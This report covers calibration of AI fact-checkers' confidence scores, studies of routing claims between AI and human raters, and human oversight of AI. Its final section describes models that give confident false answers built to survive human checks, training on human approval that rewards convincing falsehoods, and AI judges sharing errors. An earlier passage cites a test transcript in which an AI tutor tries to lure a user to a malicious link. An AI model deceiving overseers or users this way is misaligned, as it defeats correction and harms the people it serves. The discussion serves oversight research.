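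A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. If it has to answer with one word, the software can read the probabilities of "accurate" and "inaccurate" and rescale them to add up to 100%, with almost no delay. This works badly for longer answers, because there are many ways to word the same verdict. For short free-text answers, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model afterwards whether its own answer was true and read the probability of "true", which takes one more short request. Both methods require the company that runs the model to make the probabilities available, and not all companies do.

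Counting how often repeated runs agree, as Jain and colleagues did, takes the most computing. If one check takes ten seconds, fifty in a row take more than eight minutes. Running them all at once avoids most of the delay, but fifty runs for each of the 691 claims that LiveFC checked in one debate would mean 34,550 checks. Five runs per claim would take less computing, but with two possible verdicts the score could only be 60%, 80% or 100%. Agreement also shows only that the model is consistent, so a wrong verdict gets a score of 100% if all fifty runs retrieve the same outdated crime table.

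*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that combining a model's internal probabilities with a measure of its consistency gave better-calibrated confidence scores than asking the model how confident it was, on three sets of fact-checking claims. The system uses the combined score to decide whether to search further, which could save time on easy claims.

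### Scoring ten verdicts

Suppose an AI fact-checker gives ten verdicts during a debate, six about older facts and four about that day's news.

| Verdict | Subject | Stated confidence | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older fact | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | Older fact | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | Older fact | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | Older fact | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 5 | Older fact | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
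| 6 | Older fact | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 7 | Breaking news | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 8 | Breaking news | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| 9 | Breaking news | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| 10 | Breaking news | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average of the squared errors in the last column. Each squared error is (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The score here is 0.205. Lower is better, and a system that always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25.

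Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups of verdicts that have similar confidence. It is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (verdicts in group ÷ all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Four of the five verdicts given with 90% confidence are right, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10. Three of the five given with 60% confidence are right, so there is no gap. Each group contains half the verdicts, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, which looks good.

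The system is badly overconfident on breaking news, where its average confidence is 75% but only one verdict in four is right. It is underconfident on older facts, where its average confidence is also 75% but all six verdicts are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.50 for breaking news and 0.25 for older facts. The overall ECE is low because these errors go in opposite directions and mostly cancel within each confidence group. Overconfidence on breaking news also has little effect on the overall ECE when breaking news is rare. If breaking news made up 5% of all verdicts, a 50-point gap between confidence and accuracy there would add at most 0.025.

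Researchers often use the AUROC to check whether wrong verdicts have lower scores than right ones, which neither earlier measure shows directly. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The ten verdicts have an AUROC of 0.62. Giving all ten a score of 70% would reduce the ECE to zero, but it would also reduce the AUROC to 0.5.

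### Models that commit and models that hold back

In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, without web search, on 5,000 claims in 47 languages that professional fact-checkers had rated clearly true or false. They measured a model's confidence as the share of claims on which it answered a definite "true" or "false", rather than "probably false" or no verdict. They didn't ask the models for confidence scores, because earlier research had found such scores unreliable.

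Judged by how often they gave a definite verdict, the weaker models were more confident. Llama-2 7B, one of the smallest, gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of claims, and about 60% of those verdicts were correct. GPT-4o's definite verdicts were correct up to 89% of the time, but it sometimes gave one on fewer than 40% of claims. If those rates applied to the same 100 claims, Llama-2 7B would give about 35 wrong verdicts and GPT-4o about four. The one reasoning model, o1-preview, gave a definite verdict on 72% of claims and was correct on 84% of those.

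Qazi and colleagues compare this "confidence paradox" to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability. The comparison is loose because a model that withholds most verdicts and is usually right about the rest may be cautious rather than underconfident. Telling the two apart would require a probability for each claim.

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims. GPT-4o was again the most accurate and withheld the most verdicts. But Llama 3.1 70B withheld more verdicts than the much smaller 8B version (26% against 10%) and was still right less often (55% against 64%). Withholding more verdicts evidently doesn't guarantee that a model withholds the right ones.

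The differences were also large outside English. On Portuguese claims, Llama-2 7B gave definite verdicts 82% of the time and was right on 63% of them, while GPT-4 gave definite verdicts 27% of the time and was right on 81% of them. Most models also did worse on claims about poorer countries. In late 2024, checking 1,000 claims cost about $89 with o1-preview and less than ten cents with the smallest models, so newsrooms with little money were the most likely to use a model that was often confidently wrong. All nine models are now old, but a newsroom that picks a small model to save money or time should still test how often its definite verdicts are wrong.

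### What a web search does to confidence

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, since updated with tests from August 2026) compared four commercial models with and without web search on 783 questions about older facts. Search made every model more accurate, raising GPT-5 from 76% to 91% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 41% to 75%. But it also inflated the models' confidence, which made their calibration worse.

The models then answered 288 questions about facts that had changed since their training, such as who now runs a company. They were right only 61% to 71% of the time, mostly because they wrote poor queries or chose poor sources. With a separate Google search pipeline, the same models reached 85% to 91%, so the answers could be found online.

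Kale also reports accuracy by number of searches, which a reviewer might find more useful than the stated confidence score. On the older facts, GPT-5-mini was right 94% of the time when it didn't search, 86% after one search and 65% after two. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 78% of the time after one search and 35% after two. The second search probably didn't cause the errors, since models search again when a question is hard. The software already has the search count and could show it to reviewers.

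Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, isolated the effect of search on overconfidence by looking only at questions that a small model got wrong both with and without search. On one set of questions, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 86% without search, 91% with search, and 97% after training to use search. On a set of mathematics problems, confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% to 87% after training to run code. A faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

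Search doesn't always have this effect. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested AI forecasts, found that search helped on economics and sport but often made no difference or did harm in politics and science. It also cites a study by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions.

Confidence scores that are far too high can still help a reviewer choose what to check. In *BrowseConf* (2025), AI agents searched the web for facts that are hard to find. They were right at most 53% of the time when they stated 90% to 94% confidence, and almost never right when they stated less than 70%.

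On harder questions, confidence scores can fail even to rank correct answers above wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested five recent models on medical questions without search. The AUROC of GLM-5.1's stated confidence fell from 0.84 on a standard set to 0.54 on specialist questions, hardly better than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 0.54 to 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to have higher scores than its correct ones. If breaking news is similarly hard, a reviewer can't assume that scores that work on familiar claims will also work on breaking news.

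Current models also differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) describes a test in which models named the author of a text and stated how sure they were. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tended to understate their confidence, and named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% to 0.4% of answers. The share was about 3% for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time. Identifying authors isn't fact-checking, but a newsroom that changes models should not assume that 80% confidence from the new model is as reliable as it was from the old one.

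### How people read confidence

Reviewers often see no confidence score and must judge from the text how likely the AI is to be right. In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people read AI explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models' internal confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates reached only about 0.6, so the explanations failed to convey most of the information in the scores.

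People also generally thought the AI was more accurate than it was. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions on which the AI had low confidence, and it was right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a better record would expect more. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) made people more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones made them more confident than a bare "I am sure that the answer is A". The extra words didn't help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

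Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence score, such as "I am not sure" with a low score. People judged the AI's accuracy better with these responses, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most of them knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A live reviewer may also know too little to correct a doubtful verdict, but can withhold it.

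Expressions of doubt can also make people check more. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions. Most of the participants had help from an AI that was wrong half the time, and for some of them, half of the AI's answers opened with a phrase expressing doubt.

| What people saw | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
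|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI answers without doubt | 89% | 33% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but…" or similar | 89% | 40% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but…" or similar | 90% | 48% |

Having the AI express doubt in the first person worked better, perhaps because people attributed the doubt to the AI rather than to the difficulty of the question. It also made them less willing to use the system. Even so, when the AI was wrong, they did worse than people working without it.

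Kim and colleagues placed the phrases at random, so an answer with "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than one without it. The gain must therefore have come from people taking more care. Participants shown first-person doubt reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed it and 23% of those that didn't. Participants shown impersonal phrases spent about 23 seconds longer on the doubtful answers than on the others, which is more time than a live reviewer may have for the whole claim.

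The exact wording of an answer also affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 88% of answers that began "I'm sure it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If a developer translates a confidence score of 80% into "pretty sure", people may reject about half of these verdicts.

Ten of the 22 participants in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), who were checking articles based on data, took agreement between several tools as a sign that an answer was right. Findings from Lenz Research give this some support. Models often disagreed despite high stated confidence, but they agreed far more often on claims where all of them were confident. Models that are all confident and agree may still be making the same mistake.

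### Repairing the score, the text or the reading

A confidence score can fail to help a reviewer because the score is wrong, because the text doesn't reflect it, or because the reviewer ignores it. If the score is accurate but the text doesn't reflect it, the software can display the score or match the wording to it. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this case.

However, rewording answers to reflect a model's confidence doesn't help readers judge them if the confidence score is inaccurate. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) took the answers in which models had the least confidence, by three measures, and reworded them to sound unsure. This didn't help raters tell right answers from wrong ones, because the models were often confident when they were wrong.

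If reviewers ignore a reliable confidence score, the remedy has to change how they use it. The professionals Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted a reason for doubt that they could check, not just a number. The software can also use the score to decide which verdicts people review.

A newsroom can use past data to correct some confidence scores. If verdicts given 90% confidence have been right only 80% of the time, it can display 80% instead. A common method, temperature scaling, adjusts all scores with a single number. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), it cut a small model's ECE from 0.39 to 0.15 on questions about common misconceptions. But the AUROC stayed at 0.79 because the adjustment didn't change which answers had the highest scores. A reviewer would see more accurate confidence scores but still open the same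 links first.

Retraining a model can improve calibration more than adjusting its confidence scores. Xuan and colleagues rewarded a model both for right answers and for confidence that matched its accuracy, which reduced ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%. The gains carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search. A newsroom that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way, so it has to adjust the scores instead.

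These adjustments fail when the topics change. On general trivia, the same small model had an ECE of only 0.046, and temperature scaling hardly changed it. A developer who tested only on trivia would have missed the much larger calibration error on misconceptions.

The ten verdicts from the debate show how this could happen in a newsroom. An editor who used them to adjust the system's confidence scores would display 80% instead of 90% and leave 60% unchanged. If the next evening's claims were all about an earthquake that afternoon, and the system performed as it did on the four breaking-news claims, verdicts displayed at 80% would be right half the time and those at 60% would never be right.

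The editor could fit a separate adjustment for breaking news, but would need many past verdicts on claims that have since been settled, and the next story may not resemble the old ones. Until there is enough data, it may be safer to show no score for claims less than a day old, so that reviewers don't mistake a score based on older facts for evidence about the earthquake.

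## Experiments that divide the checking between AI and people

If confidence scores are reliable enough, a newsroom can use them to divide the work. The software accepts a verdict when the AI's confidence is above a threshold and sends the other claims to people. This is confidence-based routing, which some papers call hybridization. People judge these claims themselves instead of approving or rejecting the AI's verdicts. They sometimes use material the AI has collected, but their answers replace the AI's.

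### The 280 sentences that went to people

The most detailed test of routing in fact-checking is the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

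The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of the task. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and judged each claim. Jain and colleagues recruited 475 human raters through Prolific, a service that finds participants for online studies. They selected raters for general competence rather than fact-checking experience, and collected about 5.5 ratings per sentence.

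The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, a single rater on 75.1% and the majority of raters on 80.6%. Letting people decide everything would therefore have made the results worse. But people did better than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident:

| Sentences | AI right | Majority of raters right |
|---|---|---|
| 280 with AI confidence of at most 62% | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| The other 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
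| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

(The middle row follows from the other two.) Replacing the AI's verdict with the raters' majority on the 280 sentences raised total accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 sentences. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were among the 1,638 sentences that never went to people, so even perfect raters could only have raised the total to 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold after seeing the results on the same sentences, which makes routing look slightly better than it is. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, and thresholds between 62% and 70% again worked best when a later group of people rated the sentences. The later test reused the sentences and confidence scores, so it doesn't show whether a threshold chosen on one evening's claims would work on the next evening's.

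### The two conditions for routing

Jain and colleagues give two reasons for the gain. The first is that the AI's confidence scores helped predict whether its verdicts were correct. If the scores had been random, the 280 sentences would have been typical of the full set, on which the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the raters 80.6%. Sending them to people would then have lost about 20 correct verdicts instead of gaining 30. Jain and colleagues describe the scores as fairly well calibrated, but routing doesn't strictly require calibration. If every score were ten points too high, a newsroom could raise the threshold by ten points and still send the same sentences to people.

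The second reason is that people and the AI made partly different errors. On the 280 sentences, the AI's accuracy was 27 points below its overall level, while the raters' was only nine points below theirs. If these sentences had been as hard for the raters as they were for the AI, the raters would have been right on about 53% of them, and routing would have lowered the total.

Routing also makes it easier for a person to improve on the AI. The AI was wrong on 12% of all the sentences, so a reviewer who saw every verdict would need a catch rate more than seven times their false overturn rate to improve on it. On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI was wrong 39.5% of the time, so the ratio only had to exceed 1.5. In the next round of experiments, single raters without help correctly labeled 61.5% of the sentences the AI had got wrong and mislabeled 28.7% of those it had got right. Their ratio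 of 2.1 was high enough for reviewing the doubtful sentences but much too low for reviewing all of them.

### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it found hardest. They formed ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, with warnings that it could mislead. One of the nine saw a case for "accurate" beside a case for "inaccurate", a simple form of debate. These are the results for the main displays on the 280 sentences:

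| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Cases for both verdicts | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

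(The 45% was calculated from the other figures in its row.) People who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict did best when the AI was right, but much worse than people without help when it was wrong. They still over-relied on the AI when a confidence score was added, as did people who saw a verdict and a confidence score without reasoning. People who saw the verdict alone, or the reasoning without the verdict, did slightly worse when the AI was wrong, but those differences could be due to chance.

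Quoted evidence helped raters when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. One likely reason is that an AI can find a good source and misread it. In the governor's case, a rater who sees only the crime report may notice that the 15 percent fall refers to murders, but one who first reads that violent crime fell by 15 percent is more likely to miss this. The software also checked that every quotation matched the search result word for word, which ruled out invented quotations.

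The evidence for this display is weaker than it appears from the table. It was the only one of nine that clearly raised overall accuracy, with a p-value of 0.023. Even if none of the displays had any effect, there would be about a 19% chance that accuracy with at least one of them would differ this much from that of the group without help, assuming the nine comparisons were independent. It was also not clearly better than the fuller displays with reasoning.

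Warren and colleagues found that explanations didn't increase over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that summarises their experiment, adds that people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. People who said they relied less on the AI also used the evidence more. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because all of Warren and colleagues' participants saw the AI's verdict. Their experiment could measure the effect of adding an explanation, but not how much harm the verdict itself did.

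Extra pay didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The offer raised unaided raters' accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong from 61% to 67%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it. A larger reward did reduce over-reliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, but a rater who tries harder may still not find the document that settles a claim.

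### Six opinions or one

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence display with 264 people, collecting about six ratings per sentence. The majority rating was correct for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised total accuracy to 91.3%.

Much of that gain came from combining several opinions. Single raters in the same round were right on only 75.1% of the 280 sentences. With one of these raters per sentence, overall accuracy would have been about 90%. With one rater who had no AI help, it would have been about 88.7%, only a point above the AI alone. A newsroom with one reviewer on duty can expect accuracy closer to these two figures than to the 91.3%.

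Some of the raters may also have been more skilled than those in the first round, because Jain and colleagues let earlier participants take part again, so the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% can't all be credited to the evidence.

### When raters had more practice

In a later round, the same pool of raters had more experience with this task and similar ones. Single raters working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 difficult ones. Routing with a majority vote of unaided raters gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%.

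Quoted evidence no longer made a clear difference (the total with it was 90.5%). The fullest display, which showed the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered single raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters had probably learned to find good sources themselves, so the AI's evidence added little, but its verdict could still mislead them.

Jain and colleagues compared averages between rounds and didn't follow individuals, so part of the improvement may have come from better raters being more likely to return. Either way, professional fact-checkers probably resemble the practised raters more than the new ones, so an editor who tests a display on volunteers could adopt one that makes experienced staff less accurate.

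### Four minutes per sentence

None of the raters had a live deadline. Jain and colleagues told them to care more about quality than quantity, and they worked slowly:

| Round | Ratings per hour | Minutes per rating |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences, no help | 25.2 | 2.4 |
| Less confident sentences, average of ten groups | 14.2 | 4.2 |
| Less confident sentences, with evidence | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| All sentences, practised raters, average of four groups | 13.0 | 4.6 |

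Even in the fastest round, people took about seven times as long per claim as the twenty seconds a live reviewer may have. Every form of help slowed them down, and search results alone slowed them most. A reviewer with twenty seconds may not have time to read the quotations, so the evidence might not help.

Sending only some claims to people can give reviewers more time for each one. Verum Signal selected about 48 claims per debate. If 15% of them went to a person, as in Jain and colleagues' study, the reviewer would get about seven and could spend four minutes on each in less than half an hour. With LiveFC's 691 claims, the same share would be about 100 claims and nearly seven hours of work. Six ratings per claim, at four minutes each, would take 24 minutes of reviewers' time, which no live newsroom could manage without a large team. The share of doubtful claims would probably also be higher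 on a night with a lot of breaking news.

### A gain of four questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested routing on a much wider range of tasks. Their 1,886 items from nine sources included factual questions, long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. They left out 300 factual questions that the AI found too easy, used 40% of the rest to set the thresholds, and tested routing on the remaining 952.

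GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority of three lay raters was right on 49.9%. The best rule for routing questions between the AI and the raters reached 69.3%. That is 0.4 points better than the AI alone, or about four questions, and the experiment was too small to rule out chance as the cause.

The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. Software that always chose the correct answer when either the AI or the majority had it would therefore have been right on 77.8% of the questions. The actual rules fell far short of this because the AI's confidence scores did not reliably predict its errors. On the deception transcripts, the scores had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance. The rules used the AI's answer for at least 93% of the questions.

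On factual questions alone, Xu and colleagues' result is much closer to Jain and colleagues'. Routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3% on 180 questions that required web searches. Jain and colleagues also found a gain of 1.6 points, from a similar starting level. Xu and colleagues' gain comes from only three questions, so the match may be luck, but the two studies disagree less about fact-checking than their headline results suggest.

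Xu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of people and the AI on these factual questions. People did better on simple ones that a single search could answer, such as which film produced by Catherine Deneuve is the oldest. The AI did better when the answer depended on several linked facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. An editor could therefore try assigning claims to people or the AI by type as well as by confidence.

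### Two candidate answers

For questions where the AI had low confidence, Xu and colleagues gave some people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Across the 122 test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%.

When the AI's main answer was right, seeing the two candidates raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points, to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose to 24.6%, but this 5.3-point gain could be due to chance. People still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong, which Xu and colleagues call over-reliance. It isn't over-reliance by Jain and colleagues' definition, since people did no worse than they would have alone. But people who mostly follow the AI are of little use for correcting it. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

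In another test, the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people the ones it was unsure of. On 20 difficult factual questions, this raised the accuracy of the human majority from 45% to 55%, while the AI alone was right on 30%. The method worked when a question combined several facts that people could look up separately. A claim such as "crime has fallen 15 percent since I took over" has a similar structure, because a reviewer can check the date and the two crime figures one by one.

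Splitting a question into smaller ones can also leave out what it was meant to check. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The software produced ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People using this method got all 17 deception transcripts in the low-confidence test wrong. A false political claim that combines accurate figures in a misleading comparison could pass in the same way, because each part is correct.

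### Why the two studies differ

The performance gap between the AI and the majority of raters was seven points in Jain and colleagues' study, compared with 19 in Xu and colleagues' study, which deliberately included tasks where AI does far better than lay people. When the gap is that large, people rarely do better than the AI, even on questions that are hard for it.

The number of possible answers matters too. Jain and colleagues used only two labels, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong AI verdict was automatically right. On many of Xu and colleagues' questions, a person could reject a wrong answer and give another wrong one. A live fact-checker that labels claims only "accurate" or "inaccurate" has the same advantage as Jain and colleagues' system, but one with labels such as "half true" has a smaller advantage.

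The two studies also measured confidence differently. Jain and colleagues used agreement between runs of a model trained for fact-checking, while Xu and colleagues mainly used a general model's own estimates, averaged over 20 answers and then adjusted. Xu and colleagues also tried agreement between the 20 answers, but it had a worse Brier score. On the deception transcripts, neither method separated right answers from wrong ones, so the choice of method alone probably doesn't explain why routing helped so little in their study.

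Both studies used lay raters from Prolific, but the working conditions differed. Xu and colleagues encouraged people to spend no more than ten minutes on a task, and let them use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Some of the "unaided" answers may therefore repeat another AI's mistakes, which would make human and AI errors overlap more and reduce the potential gain from routing.

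### Equal accuracy was not enough

In a newer study, Shi and colleagues separated errors due to weak raters from errors due to routing items to the wrong rater. On 3,957 items from eight sources, the majority of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right 65.3% of the time. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

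Yet when Shi and colleagues tried many combinations of models, confidence scores and forms of help, routing claims between AI and people did on average 0.3 points worse than the better of the two alone, even with the best routing rule for each test. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.73, so it was somewhat informative but didn't reliably show when to believe a person. Making people as accurate as the AI is therefore not enough to make routing work.

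AI help made people's answers more like the AI's. When raters saw three candidate answers, the majority was right on 20.6% of the items that Sonnet had got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. On one set of factual questions, the candidates lowered overall accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistant that produced them couldn't search the web, so this is weak evidence about a fact-checker that can. Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons between displays as observational, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

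Someone who always picked the correct answer when either people or one model had given it would have been right 78% to 79% of the time. Picking the same way between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have been right 75% of the time. The two models shared more errors with each other than either shared with people. A newsroom that replaces its reviewer with a second AI may therefore lose some corrections, even if the second AI is more accurate than the reviewer.

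Rishub Jain, lead author of the DeepMind study, worked on all three of these studies, so the less favourable later results come partly from a researcher who had already reported that routing could work.

### A hundred experiments on human-AI teams

The modest results in the later studies are typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

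When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on both fake hotel reviews and bird photographs. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On the photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

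This helps explain why routing produced a gain in Jain and colleagues' study. The AI did better than the raters across all the sentences, and teams usually lose accuracy in that situation. But routing gave people only the 280 doubtful sentences, where they did better than the AI and a team therefore had a good chance of beating it.

In more than 95% of the teams in the 2024 review, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much like a reviewer who approves or rejects a verdict. Adding explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their teams did better than either people alone or AI alone, with an average effect size of 0.22, but with so few results this could be due to chance.

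Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, extended the comparison to generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Teams that divided the work tended to do better. But only 171 results included the AI working alone, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong.

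*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the papers in the 2024 review and points out that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. AI explanations were associated with better team results when people found out afterwards whether they had been right, and with worse results when they didn't. The authors call this tentative because few experiments have varied feedback directly. The pattern suggests that a newsroom should tell reviewers how their past decisions turned out, especially if it shows them the AI's reasoning.

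### What happens as the AI improves

A better AI could remove the gain from routing. If a newer model were right on 80% of the 280 difficult sentences and one practised rater on about 74%, sending them to the rater would lower the total number of correct answers. The newsroom could lower the threshold and send people only the most doubtful claims, but those people would then correct fewer errors.

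The two main studies used Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, which are well behind current models, so the 62% threshold and the share of claims below it shouldn't be reused for newer ones. If newer models mostly eliminate the mistakes that are easy to notice, raters might also struggle more with the errors that remain.

In Xu and colleagues' study, people could still correct some of the AI's errors, but the AI was often confident when it made them, so the software didn't send those questions to people. About 125 errors in Jain and colleagues' study went unreviewed for the same reason. Better evidence displays can't help people catch such errors, because people never see them.

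Software could use other signs that the AI may be wrong, such as the type of claim. Shi and colleagues had a language model decide from a question's content whether to trust a person or the AI. This method found more of the useful human corrections than checking for agreement between runs, but it also replaced more of the AI's right answers with wrong ones. A simpler rule might send every claim less than a day old to a person, whatever the AI's confidence, but none of these studies tested that.

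Jain and colleagues call the benefit of combining people and AI a moving target, because the people change as well as the AI. A newsroom would need to retest its threshold and display whenever it changed models or its reviewers gained experience. The test would have to include both confident and doubtful AI verdicts. Reviewers would have to judge some claims alone and others with the AI's evidence, in the time they would have in normal work.

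## Overseeing AI claims that people cannot check for themselves

The raters in Jain and colleagues' study were already overseeing an AI, since the sentences they checked came from a chatbot. Jain and colleagues chose the task partly because chatbots' false statements are a safety problem that people already struggle to deal with.

Like a live reviewer, a person who oversees an AI has to accept or reject claims from a faster and often better-informed system, such as that a program has no security holes or that a summary leaves out nothing important. Developers also train models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, so an error that a rater approves can affect many later answers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect oversight to get harder as the ability gap between an AI and its overseer widens.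 Their plan for very capable systems therefore uses AI for part of the oversight.

### Where fact-checking is the easier case

Most claims in a debate concern public facts, and most are eventually settled. If a reviewer approves a wrong verdict about crime, the newsroom can count the error when new crime figures come out days later. But no published data will show whether an AI's summary of 10,000 documents left out the one that mattered. Researchers mostly study oversight on questions with known answers, so their results may not hold for the questions that worry them most.

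Errors also differ in cause. Shah and colleagues separate mistakes, where an AI doesn't know that its output will do harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Their example of misalignment is an AI that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although it knows they are wrong. They use "know" broadly enough to include a bias learned in training. An AI fact-checker that confuses murders with violent crime has made a mistake, and a reviewer who reads the report can find it. If training has favoured answers that survive this kind of check, the remaining errors will be harder to find.

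Unlike a politician being fact-checked during a debate, a model may learn from its raters' decisions which claims they let through. Training on hurried human approval can raise approval without making answers more correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback encouraged convincing but false answers.

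An AI overseer may also share the blind spots of the system it checks. In an extreme example, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one AI judge was confident and wrong. A panel of three other AI judges gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them, so a developer who relied on the panel for a second opinion would have corrected at most one error. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, which would make the overlap look worse than it is.

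### Two AIs argue before a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half of the time.

In early experiments, people judged questions about stories they hadn't read, while the debaters could quote from the text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after hearing one human adviser. Debates between AIs brought no gain (78%, against 80% with one AI adviser). The AI debaters quoted much less of the story than the human debaters did. Judges also did better when the AI adviser was lying than when it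 was honest, perhaps because it lied badly. Newer models are probably better at lying.

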